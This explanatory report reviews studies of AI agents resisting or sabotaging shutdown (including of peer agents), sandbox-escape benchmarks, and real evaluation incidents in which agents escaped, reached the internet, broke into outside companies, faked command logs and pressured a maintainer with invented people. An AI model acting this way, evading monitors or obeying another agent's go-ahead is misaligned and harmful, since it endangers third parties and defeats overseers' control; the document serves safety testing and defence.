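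The timing of the order to stop had opposite effects on different models. On one set of tasks, DeepSeek's non-compliance rose from 1.6% near the start of the recordings to 6.1% near the end, when there was more nearly finished work to protect. On another set, Qwen's fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mostly because it questioned later orders less often. A test that gave the order only at the halfway point would have missed both changes.

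The agents' explanations are weaker evidence than these comparisons. A separate model sorted the explanations into categories, and in the set with the fewest failures, about half the non-compliant responses contained no reason. Biyani and colleagues don't list a wish to keep running as a separate reason, but that doesn't rule it out.

The test also doesn't cover what an agent does before the order to stop arrives, so an agent that had persuaded its operator never to give one would get a perfect score. Because the researchers blocked the agents' commands and recorded only their replies, the results don't show whether an agent would have interfered with a real stop. Grok 4.6's low rate here therefore doesn't mean it would do better than Grok 4 in Palisade's experiment.

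A related test examines whether agents stop without an order. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), agents work through an analysis in stages and should halt if an earlier stage has failed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra halted correctly in 23% of these cases. When the instructions said that a justified halt would count as completing the work, it halted correctly in 79%, but the share of cases in which it correctly continued fell from 82% to 67%. The other 12 agents all halted correctly in fewer than 50% of cases, even with those instructions. So pressure to finish explains much of Astra's failure to stop, but it can't be the main problem for every model.

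### When another agent faces the shutdown

*Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems* is the study mentioned earlier, in which agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs and 8.4% of control runs. Knecht, Schaller, Summerfield and Hagendorff, of the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford, published it on 23 September 2026. They tested 17 models in simulated environments, as Financial Express reports.

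According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), a German report on the study, the researchers told the agents only to explore their environment. The agents had no task that a shutdown would interrupt, so they could not have been protecting unfinished work, which is the explanation that fits Palisade's experiment best.

The control runs address a different doubt, that agents exploring a system may break things by accident, including a shutdown mechanism. If the control runs measure such accidents, they account for about eight of the 38 cases in every hundred multi-agent runs, and the other 30 need another explanation. However, press accounts do not describe what the control runs involved, so it is hard to tell exactly which causes they rule out.

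The researchers varied other parts of the set-up. Interference rose when the shutdown was harder to reverse and when more agents took part, and it fell when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger. Forbidding interference reduced it but did not eliminate it. Presenting shutdowns as routine reduced it considerably. Giving the agents an unrelated task almost stopped it, but interference rose again if the task itself triggered the shutdown.

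Confusion about instructions does not easily explain why permanence or familiarity would matter. Those results look more like a preference for keeping a partner running, but a strong preference should not almost vanish when the agents have something else to do. Agents with no task may instead treat a partner's upcoming shutdown as the problem they are supposed to solve, especially if the scene resembles a story in which loyal companions rescue each other. The experiment does not rule out either explanation, and neither would justify letting such agents oversee one another's shutdowns without testing them first.

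Potter, Crispino and colleagues found something similar earlier, in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026). They told models only about their past dealings with another model, and the models still protected it from shutdown, at rates of up to 99% for the most cooperative partners. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), the researchers' colleague Dawn Song says the prompts did not emphasize finishing a task, so such emphasis is unlikely to explain the behavior. Fortune contrasts this with a Google DeepMind finding that models almost stopped using sabotage to protect themselves once prompts no longer stressed the goal.

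The presence of another model can also change how a model handles its own shutdown. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes an experiment that gave models the same kind of decision with and without information about a peer. With that information, self-preservation rose from 1% to 43% in GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% in Gemini 3 Flash. These are older models, but the comparison is a good reason to repeat any single-agent shutdown test with other agents present.

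### A stop that does not need the model's consent

All these experiments are artificial, and models may behave differently when a scenario looks like a test. Perez adds that nobody knows how often models resist shutdown in real use, and points out that even a firm instruction is only one more consideration in a model's decision. But an operator can design a good stop without knowing what the model would do, because the harness can stop the model's actions either way.

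Munirathinam compared letting an agent decide whether to obey a halt notice with having the harness enforce it. On a simulated task, the notice appeared in the results that the agent received from its tools. In the enforced version, the harness looked for the notice and ended the run as soon as it appeared. Across six models, agents stopped by themselves in 28 of 120 runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of those. The harness stopped all 120 and halted none of the 60 runs without a notice.

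The harness could not refuse a stop command, so its perfect score is only a check on the engineering, as Munirathinam acknowledges. The 23% result is more useful because it shows how little an operator gains by relying on a request. The test used mostly older models, and newer ones might cooperate more often, but the harness would work without their cooperation.

An earlier experiment by Munirathinam also separated noticing an order from obeying it. GPT-4o and its smaller version never acknowledged a halt notice that appeared among the results of their commands. When the same notice arrived as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it in all 20 runs but still finished the task each time. In the same set-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs when the notice was among its command results. For models like GPT-4o, making the order more visible would raise the acknowledgement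 rate without making them more likely to stop.

A stop in the harness doesn't stop programs that run outside it, and it also fails if the agent can alter the harness. Tests of the model's behaviour are useful for assessing this second risk. If a model interferes with a dummy mechanism in even a few runs, its operators should assume that it might interfere with a real one, and keep the stop's controls, credentials and records out of its reach. A test that finds no interference is weaker evidence, and it would be unwise to leave those controls exposed because of it.

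Cooperation still makes the clean-up easier, because an agent that accepts a stop can save its work, leave files in a usable state and list the tasks it has started. Operators can first ask the agent to do this within a short time limit, after which the harness ends the run regardless of the agent's reply.

A stop may also depend directly on a model's willingness in one case, when a model gives the order, as OpenAI's monitoring model can through Control Room. If that model hesitated to stop an agent it had worked with, even a working shutdown system would never receive the command. Operators can test this with a harmless run in which the monitor sees clear grounds for stopping a familiar agent, then compare its response with how it handles an agent it hasn't worked with.

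## Testing whether a sandbox holds an AI agent

An operator can keep the shutdown controls out of an agent's reach only if the agent's sandbox holds. The most direct test is to put a capable agent in the sandbox and tell it to escape, but if it succeeds, it can reach whatever is outside.

Testers build the sandbox inside a stronger one. They place a flag, a worthless file containing a short secret text, between the two barriers. An agent that can produce the text has crossed the inner barrier but is still behind the outer one. A fume hood test uses a harmless gas in place of the toxic vapour. A sandbox test uses the real agent, but the flag replaces the passwords, customer records or other computers that an escaping agent might reach.

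### A container inside a virtual machine

The main published test of this kind is SandboxEscapeBench, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, released in March 2026 with a co-author from the University of Oxford. It puts the agent in a container inside a virtual machine. Containers are the usual sandbox in open-source agent software. Programs in a container can access only their own files and processes, but they share the computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, with everything outside. The virtual machine imitates a complete computer with its own kernel.

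*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes 18 scenarios, each with a deliberate weakness of a kind security researchers had already made public. The weaknesses are in three layers of software.

| Layer | What it does | Scenarios | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | Manages containers across several machines | 4 | 2 to 5 |
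| Runtime | Starts and runs each container | 8 | 1 to 3 |
| Kernel | Controls the hardware for all programs | 6 | 2 to 5 |

A difficulty 1 scenario has an obvious configuration mistake, such as a container with privileges it does not need, that a security professional could exploit in under ten minutes. A difficulty 5 scenario would take the same person one to two hours. One expert set the ratings, and two others rated the scenarios independently. No two experts differed by more than two levels on any scenario.

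The agent can run commands inside the container. It is told that it is playing an escape game, that it may do anything necessary to win, and where the flag is, but it is not told about the weakness. An attempt counts as an escape only if the agent submits the exact text of the flag.

That strict rule was necessary because testers who believed DeepSeek-R1's claims would have recorded many escapes that never happened. The model submitted an average of 21 wrong flags per attempt and falsely claimed success in 87% of the failed attempts that the researchers checked for this.

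The researchers also wrote a solution for every scenario to prove that escape was possible. If it isn't, an agent's failure to escape can look like evidence that the sandbox is secure. In Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench*, a similar set of 15 challenges, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed one because the service it was supposed to find was missing from the test.

### How often the agents got out

Each model made 90 attempts, five at each scenario. The researchers capped the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, in each attempt. The percentages for the last four models in the table are calculated from the number of failed attempts.

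| Model | Tokens allowed per attempt | Attempts that ended in escape |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% |

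In the first round, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 each escaped in 40% of attempts at difficulty level 3 and in none at levels 4 and 5. Opus 4.5's overall score implies that it escaped every time at levels 1 and 2. Those two levels matter most to ordinary companies because they contain the mistakes people make when they set up containers in a hurry.

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, solved all 18 scenarios at least once, including the hardest ones, which had previously been unsolved. It had 40 times as many tokens as the models in the first round, so some of the improvement may come from the extra tokens.

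Among the first models, success rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the budget, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of percentage points. Many attempts cost only about a dollar, which also makes it cheap to try again. If one attempt has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of escaping, 300 attempts would produce at least one escape 95% of the time. Whether retries or longer attempts work better depends on the weakness. In one scenario, the successful attempts all used similar numbers of tokens, which suggests that escaping takes a certain amount of work. In another, the token counts varied widely, so several short attempts might work better than one long one.

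As in the shutdown tests, a few runs prove little. An agent that fails to escape in all five attempts could still have a 45% chance of escaping per attempt, at the 95% confidence level. A test can also overstate how well the sandbox contains the agent if it gives the agent less time, fewer tokens or fewer attempts than it will have in real use.

To test whether agents struggled more to find a weakness or to exploit it, the researchers told two models what the weakness was. Both improved a lot with small budgets. With larger budgets, the hint still roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on the hard scenarios but helped GPT-5 little. Hiding how a sandbox works may therefore slow some agents down, but it is poor protection against an agent with plenty of time.

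### Routes nobody had planned

While Marchand and colleagues were developing the test, models found four unintended ways to reach the flag. Two used the virtual machine software's default login details, which the researchers had left in place. The other two exploited flaws in the same old kernel that were easier to use than the intended one.

The two cases involving default logins are more worrying. The agents got only as far as the virtual machine, where the flag was, but the software for the outer barrier had opened a way through the inner one, which shows that adding a layer can also add weaknesses. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* acknowledges that such gaps appear easily even when a security-conscious team builds the sandbox.

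The researchers found these routes by comparing records of successful escapes with the planned solutions, then closed each one. An unplanned route spoils a benchmark's measurement because the agent has not done the task being scored. But finding one is probably the most valuable result for an operator testing a sandbox before use.

Newer models also broke their own sandboxes. The researchers counted 75 failed attempts in which the agent's actions left it unable to run further commands, and in 18 of those, the whole virtual machine stopped responding. All 14 of Mythos Preview's failures were of this kind, so its 84% may understate what it can do. Because the container shares the virtual machine's kernel, an agent that crashes the kernel brings down both without escaping the virtual machine. Testers need a monitor outside the virtual machine, because one inside would go down too.

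### What the flag leaves out

A captured flag proves that at least one route through the barrier exists. If the agent doesn't capture the flag, "contained" can mean either that the sandbox blocked the agent or that the agent never made a successful attempt, according to Inspect Evals' guide. In 92% of its failures, GPT-5.2 stopped using its tools before its budget ran out, which may partly explain why it did much worse than the older GPT-5.

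Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reports that all the escapes in the original SandboxEscapeBench results used known mistakes or published flaws, and that the tests revealed no new ones. These results are weak evidence about how well a correctly configured, fully updated container would hold an agent, because every scenario contained a known weakness, and an agent with an easy way out has no reason to look for a harder one.

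SandboxBench comes closer to answering that question. One of its challenges uses a default container with no planted weakness, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not escape from it. That is mildly encouraging, but that model dates from 2025, and current ones are far better at finding flaws. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in an unnamed security firm's tests, one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found had been missed by every other leading model tested. The default container needs another test with models of that strength.

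The flag also shows only whether an agent can reach the place where testers put it. Most sandboxes share some services with other systems. OpenAI's agents, for example, used a shared software store to get into the company's research network, and a test that left out the store would have missed that route.

An agent may be able to do harm without leaving the container. In three SandboxBench challenges, it has to send a secret out past network restrictions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded at all three. To count as an escape, SandboxEscapeBench requires the agent to read a file outside the container, while SandboxBench requires it to write one. Under SandboxBench's definition, an agent that could copy customer records but not change them would count as contained.

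Marchand and colleagues also exclude attacks through the hardware, attempts to persuade staff, and escapes from the virtual machine itself. Their test is harsher than real life in one respect, because nobody watches the agent or intervenes. They warn against treating the scores as the chance of a break-in at a defended company.

### Whether the agent would try

SandboxEscapeBench tests an agent's ability to escape, since it tells the agent to do so. A test of inclination gives the agent ordinary work in a deliberately weakened sandbox and checks whether it goes out of bounds without permission. The weakness has to be easy to find, because otherwise an agent that stayed inside might have missed it.

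Anthropic published results from more than 1,800 such scenarios in November 2026. Most of the tasks required the agent to escape. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

Two weeks later, the company described a test called Siren, with somewhat different figures. According to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, a French report, the researchers built 26 sandboxes from five common tools and gave each one a configuration mistake or an easily found flaw. The agent receives a routine maintenance job, and something useful for it, such as a login or a file, is placed outside the sandbox. Some messages urge the agent to search everywhere or to hurry, but none permits it to leave. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue*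 (2026) adds that an agent that breaks out lands in a second sandbox with no connection to the real world.

| Model | Used outside credentials or files (9 November) | Misused what it found (Siren, 24 November) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 12.7% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.6% to 1.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6% to 1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6% to 1.6% |

The figures probably differ because the definitions of misuse differ. Siren counts only what any reasonable reading of the task would forbid. In both sets of results, the figures are far higher for the two older models than for the newer ones, which makes the improvement more believable.

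By a third count, the newest models in Siren looked at what was outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. SandboxEscapeBench treats reading a file outside the sandbox as an escape, so it would count some of these cases as escapes. This higher figure matters to an operator with confidential data outside the sandbox, while one who worries mainly about agents changing things can give more weight to the lower figure.

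In a typical case of misuse, the agent read login credentials outside the sandbox and used them to run a command, having concluded that its task allowed this. When the researchers described the sandbox in the agent's instructions and added six rules, including one to stop and report if the task needed more access, the models went outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. The newest models still did so in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, but Mythos 5 did so in almost a quarter.

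Giving agents a way to report a gap to the people in charge of the sandbox also reduced the rate, by 7 to 33 percentage points. This takes little effort, and someone may then fix the gap.

The results do not show how often Claude goes out of bounds in everyday use. The scenarios were designed to tempt the models, and Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), a Brazilian report, notes that the models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products. The four newest models also mentioned that they might be in a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. The researchers do not know how much of the newer models' restraint comes from suspecting a test and how much from training.

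### Putting ability and inclination together

An agent escapes only if the sandbox has a gap, the agent would try to get through it, and the agent is able to. The rough chance of an escape during one task is therefore

g × w × a

where g is the chance that the sandbox has a gap, w is the chance that the agent tries to use it, and a is the chance that it succeeds if it tries.

Suppose, for illustration, that g is 5% and a is 50%. An operator running 10,000 tasks a day should then expect about 98 escapes a day if w is 39%, as for Mythos 5 in the November figures, and about eight if w is 3.1%, as for Mythos 5.2. This twelvefold reduction in inclination is worth having, but the operator still needs the sandbox.

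The actual number of escapes is unlikely to be near the average of eight, because operators usually create all their sandboxes from one template, so either all of them have the gap or none do. In this example, there is a 95% chance of no escapes and a 5% chance of about 155 a day. Finding the gap before the first task would prevent all of them, but that requires testing the sandbox itself.

Ability tests also have an advantage over inclination tests, which must assume that the agent would behave the same way if it did not suspect it was being tested. If an agent can't escape when it is trying its hardest, its inclinations hardly matter. But the strongest models now score so high on ability tests that operators cannot rely only on an agent being unable to escape, at least where a sandbox has a known weakness.

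### Who tests the outer barrier?

A nested test is safe only if the outer barrier holds. SandboxEscapeBench's virtual machine had no known vulnerabilities, but it could have had undiscovered ones. Testing it in the same way would require a third barrier around it, and testing that one would require a fourth. This regress objection becomes more serious as agents improve, because the outer barrier has to withstand an agent that has defeated the inner one.

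The outermost barrier can be physical. A computer with no network cable and no wireless hardware cannot send anything over a network, whatever flaws its software has, and a person can check for both by looking. But the model behind an agent usually runs on other servers, so testers who disconnect the computer have to bring the model inside too or leave one narrow connection open. They also cannot run tests that need the internet. Internet access used to be standard in UK AISI's tests of hacking ability and no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

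Where full disconnection is impractical, testers can use layers that fail for different reasons. Nested containers share a kernel, so a single kernel flaw could open both. A container inside a virtual machine is better, because the agent would have to exploit one flaw in the container or its kernel and then another in the software that runs the virtual machine. Marchand and colleagues cite advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to treat a virtual machine as the minimum and put a container inside it.

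Shared faults take away much of the benefit of a second layer, as they do with two shutdown valves in one pipe. If each layer has a 1% chance of a hidden gap, both have one in 1 in 10,000 cases when the gaps are independent, but in about 1 in 900 when a tenth of the gaps affect both layers. The default logins in SandboxEscapeBench were a shared weakness.

Before admitting an agent, testers can check the outer barrier by running a small, fixed program inside the sandbox. The program tries to contact forbidden addresses, read a planted file on the outer computer and use logins that should not work. This is safer than testing with an agent because, if an attempt succeeds, the program only reports it.

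Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. A program that tried to open an outside web page before each run would very probably have revealed the connection.

To check that the probe itself works, testers should also have it contact one address that the sandbox permits, since a broken network connection would otherwise look like perfect containment. They can open a harmless gap on purpose and see whether the probe reports it. They should run the probe whenever the sandbox starts, because a configuration change can introduce a gap.

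A fixed probe, like a partial-stroke test of a valve, finds only the faults it can reach, however often it runs. Discovering a new flaw or combining two small mistakes into a way out still takes an agent, so testers can start with a weak one and move to stronger ones only after fixing what each finds. They can also plant a second flag beyond the virtual machine, connect it to an alarm, and end the test as soon as anything reads it.

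## Tests that caused the harm themselves

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 happened during a safety test. Staff wanted to know whether a slowing turbine could power the reactor's cooling pumps until the backup generators started. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*, they treated this as a test of the non-nuclear part of the plant and did not coordinate it properly with the people responsible for reactor safety, so the plan lacked adequate precautions.

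The plan required staff to block the emergency core cooling system, which supplies water if normal cooling fails. They blocked it at 2 p.m. on 25 April, but the test was delayed, and the reactor ran at half power without the system for about 11 hours. In a review, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that this did not contribute to the accident, but saw it as a sign that the plant lacked a safety culture.

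The reactor's power then fell far below the level planned for the test, but the operators went ahead. To keep the reactor running, they had withdrawn most of the control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. The reserve of rods left in the core was below the permitted minimum. The operators probably did not know this, because the computer that calculated the reserve was 50 metres from their desk, took 10 to 15 minutes per calculation and had become unreliable.

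When the operators at Chernobyl ordered an emergency shutdown, the withdrawn control rods began to move into the core together. Each rod had a graphite section below the part that absorbs neutrons, and this graphite pushed water out of the lower core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction there sped up. The IAEA says the shutdown "may well have been the decisive contributory factor" in the accident.

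Specialists had found this fault at a Lithuanian plant in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants and promised to change the design but never did, apparently because many people believed that the conditions in which the fault mattered would never occur. The test created those conditions almost exactly. Staff had blocked an automatic shutdown signal for the test, but the IAEA no longer thinks that signal would have saved the reactor, because it would have inserted the same rods.

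At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a test apparently left an emergency system disabled. Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators began to stop, according to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, a copy of the official account from the local group TMIA. The emergency pumps started, but a closed valve on each of the two emergency lines blocked the water, and the operators took eight minutes to notice. Staff had closed the valves two days earlier to test the emergency pumps and probably never reopened them, although investigators could not rule out a later mistake.

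The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that a maintenance tag had hidden one of the two valve lights, and that nobody systematically checked the valves when shifts changed. The commission did not think the eight minutes greatly affected the outcome. A relief valve that stuck open caused most of the damage. But because the valves on both emergency lines were closed, the second line could not back up the first.

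### OpenAI's hacking evaluation

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the filters, instructions and auto-review that restrain the models its customers use. The company monitored agents' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these evaluations. It therefore relied mostly on the sandbox to contain the agents.

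The sandbox had no direct internet connection. Agents could install software only through the company's shared software store, which was connected to the internet so that it could fetch new packages. An agent that could misuse the store could therefore reach the internet through it. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in the store.

The agents had been misusing the store for weeks. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store asking if any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. On 26 May, agents reached the internet through it. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this at the time, but the leaders who dealt with the store's failure in July did not know how much the agents were communicating.

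| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Gained administrator access to the store | |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal research network | Staff investigated an alert and advised that there was no need to stop the run |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began rebuilding it |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations |
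| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19 July | Took control of a group of OpenAI's research computers | Staff received an alert and began stopping the evaluation |

The rebuilt store came back into use early on 6 July. At midday, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, but another succeeded just after midnight on 8 July. Anyone who had checked only the failed attempts would have thought the repair had worked.

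At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 servers, copied four private collections of code and obtained credentials for several internal systems. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, took over a machine outside their container and created another administrator account.

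Greg Casar, a US congressman, asked OpenAI how often its models had reached the internet without authorisation, and later wrote that the company had not answered.

### Tasks that no model had solved

No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. They made up 22% of the tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. A task from this group was therefore about

(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47

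times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved. The evaluation's makers say that some tasks may be impossible, because not every weakness in a program can be used to break into it. Agents that had worked on a task for longer were also more likely to join the board, and OpenAI had let some of them work for far longer than its customers can.

Two researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The agents in the evaluation were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands used the board. Those agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

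OpenAI and METR give slightly different motives for the attack on Hugging Face. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models were looking for the solutions to the tasks. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags within hours of setting up the board. The agents believed the automatic scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

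OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores. If METR is right, hiding the solutions better would not have prevented the attack, but telling the agents how OpenAI would score them might have removed much of the reason for it.

The records were so long that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also tampered with some of the records. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the tampering it saw changed the logs that its graders and monitors read.

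Some agents read the board, called the activity unethical and left. Another hesitated because its instructions did not cover attacking an outside company, but went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated that message as authorisation, though no person had given any.

### Evaluations left online by mistake

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In August, the company found a seventh run, from January, among transcripts that its first search had missed.

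Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers, had built all of these evaluations. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In one exercise, the invented target company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the invented company, broke into the real one and accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. A third model, used only for research, could not reach its target. It scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

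The first known incident dates from January, and Anthropic stopped its hacking evaluations on 23 July, so nobody noticed the open connection for about six months. Occasional spot checks would hardly have helped, because a random sample of 100 of the 141,006 transcripts would have had only about a 0.4% chance of including one of the six runs.

Two other companies reported incidents in evaluations run by Irregular. OpenAI (2026) said on 4 August that one of its models had broken into a real website, again because an invented target had the same name. Meta said one of its models had broken into another company's service after a configuration mistake by Irregular gave the model internet access, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Irregular said this was the same environment fault that Anthropic had disclosed and involved no escape from a sandbox.

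These disclosures are partly evidence that models from three developers share a dangerous tendency, but the same faulty environment lies behind all of them. Because of that, the number of companies affected is little evidence of how often evaluators in general leave a test online.

Google had similar cases. The software developer Willison (2026) writes that the company learned in July that one of its models had broken into real companies' systems three times, and disclosed the intrusions in September after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Google said it had not thought them worth disclosing because the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real.

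A model that stops by itself once may not do so the next time. Anthropic later restarted its research model from earlier points in the run where it had stopped, and in most of these reruns it continued the attack. The company now thinks the original result may have been luck.

### What the models took to be real

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had been told it had no internet access and treated what it found as part of the exercise. Anthropic has since partly withdrawn that view. It now says the models reasoned in a biased way, by explaining away evidence that the internet was real, and acted recklessly, by continuing when doing so could cause harm.

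To test this, its researchers edited the evidence in Mythos 5's run and restarted the model from that point. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to admit that it might do harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In separate tests, new copies of the model received individual results from the run without the rest of the record. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident.

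Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often.

In a simulated copy of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models always wrote first that they were in a simulation, which was true this time, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

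Telling the model that everything was simulated made the open connection more dangerous. A model that treats its surroundings as simulated has less reason to hold back, so testers need to be sure the claim is true before they make it. Leaving out that instruction would be safer but might change how the model behaves in the test.

### An evaluation left online on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker could. It had also switched off the developers' filters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes this deliberate access from the mistake in Irregular's environment.

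AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. The rate of unauthorised actions was far higher than in Anthropic's search, but most of the runs Anthropic searched probably had no internet connection.

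In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

Part of the explanation is again that the task seemed impossible. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the task's limits. But agents also took unauthorised actions in some runs with correct instructions, so fixing the tasks would not have been enough.

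The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. AISI says it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not review that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

### Where the stop chain broke

Detection was slow in most of these tests. OpenAI's agents had been back on the internet for eleven and a half days when the alert came on 19 July. By then Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion but not who was behind it. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. AISI noticed on the fourth day, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. It had no monitor on the evaluation itself.

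An agent can also mislead the monitor that watches it. Anthropic tested new monitors that review agents' reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they, like the model, concluded from its reasoning that the environment was simulated. The company's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour.

OpenAI's weakest step was deciding to stop. In late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, people there knew about the message board or the intrusions into the store, but they did not keep the evaluations stopped. AISI stopped all its runs within about an hour of its alert, and Anthropic stopped its hacking evaluations on the day it began its search.

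The evidence each team had may explain much of this difference. AISI's staff quickly found a malicious change to a public project, and Anthropic's staff knew what had just happened at OpenAI. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders saw agents in a hacking evaluation scanning an internal network, behavior that could be mistaken for overenthusiastic work on the task.

Separating the command from the halt is harder. OpenAI did not explain in its account how much of the five and a half hours on 19 July it spent investigating, deciding or finding the right jobs to stop. At Chernobyl, the command went out and the control rods moved, but inserting them raised the reactor's power.

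An agent may also need a way to abort its own task. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abort its task and found no way to do so. Anthropic has not investigated this incident as closely as the others, but any evaluator could check whether a test lacks a way for the agent to abort.

At Three Mile Island, nobody confirmed after the test that the valves were open again. At OpenAI, responders blocked the routes they knew the agents had used and then restarted the evaluations. The company's report lists these repairs but describes no test of whether agents could still get out of the rebuilt store.

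### Check the barrier before admitting the agent

A simple check, such as running the small probe program described earlier, would have been enough for Irregular's environments. Its customers could also have run the probe instead of relying on a shared understanding that the environments were offline. Anthropic lists checking every route to the internet before an evaluation among the measures that could have prevented its incidents.

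Testers can also make a mistake less harmful by carefully choosing the names and addresses of invented targets. In two of the incidents, an invented company had the same name as a real one. Internet standards reserve some address endings, such as ".test", that never lead to a public website, so a target with such an address would have no real counterpart for an agent to find.

At OpenAI, the direct connection was blocked, but the agents got out by discovering new flaws in a service they were allowed to use, so a simple probe would not have been enough. To find such flaws in advance, testers would have to let capable agents attack the service from inside a second barrier.

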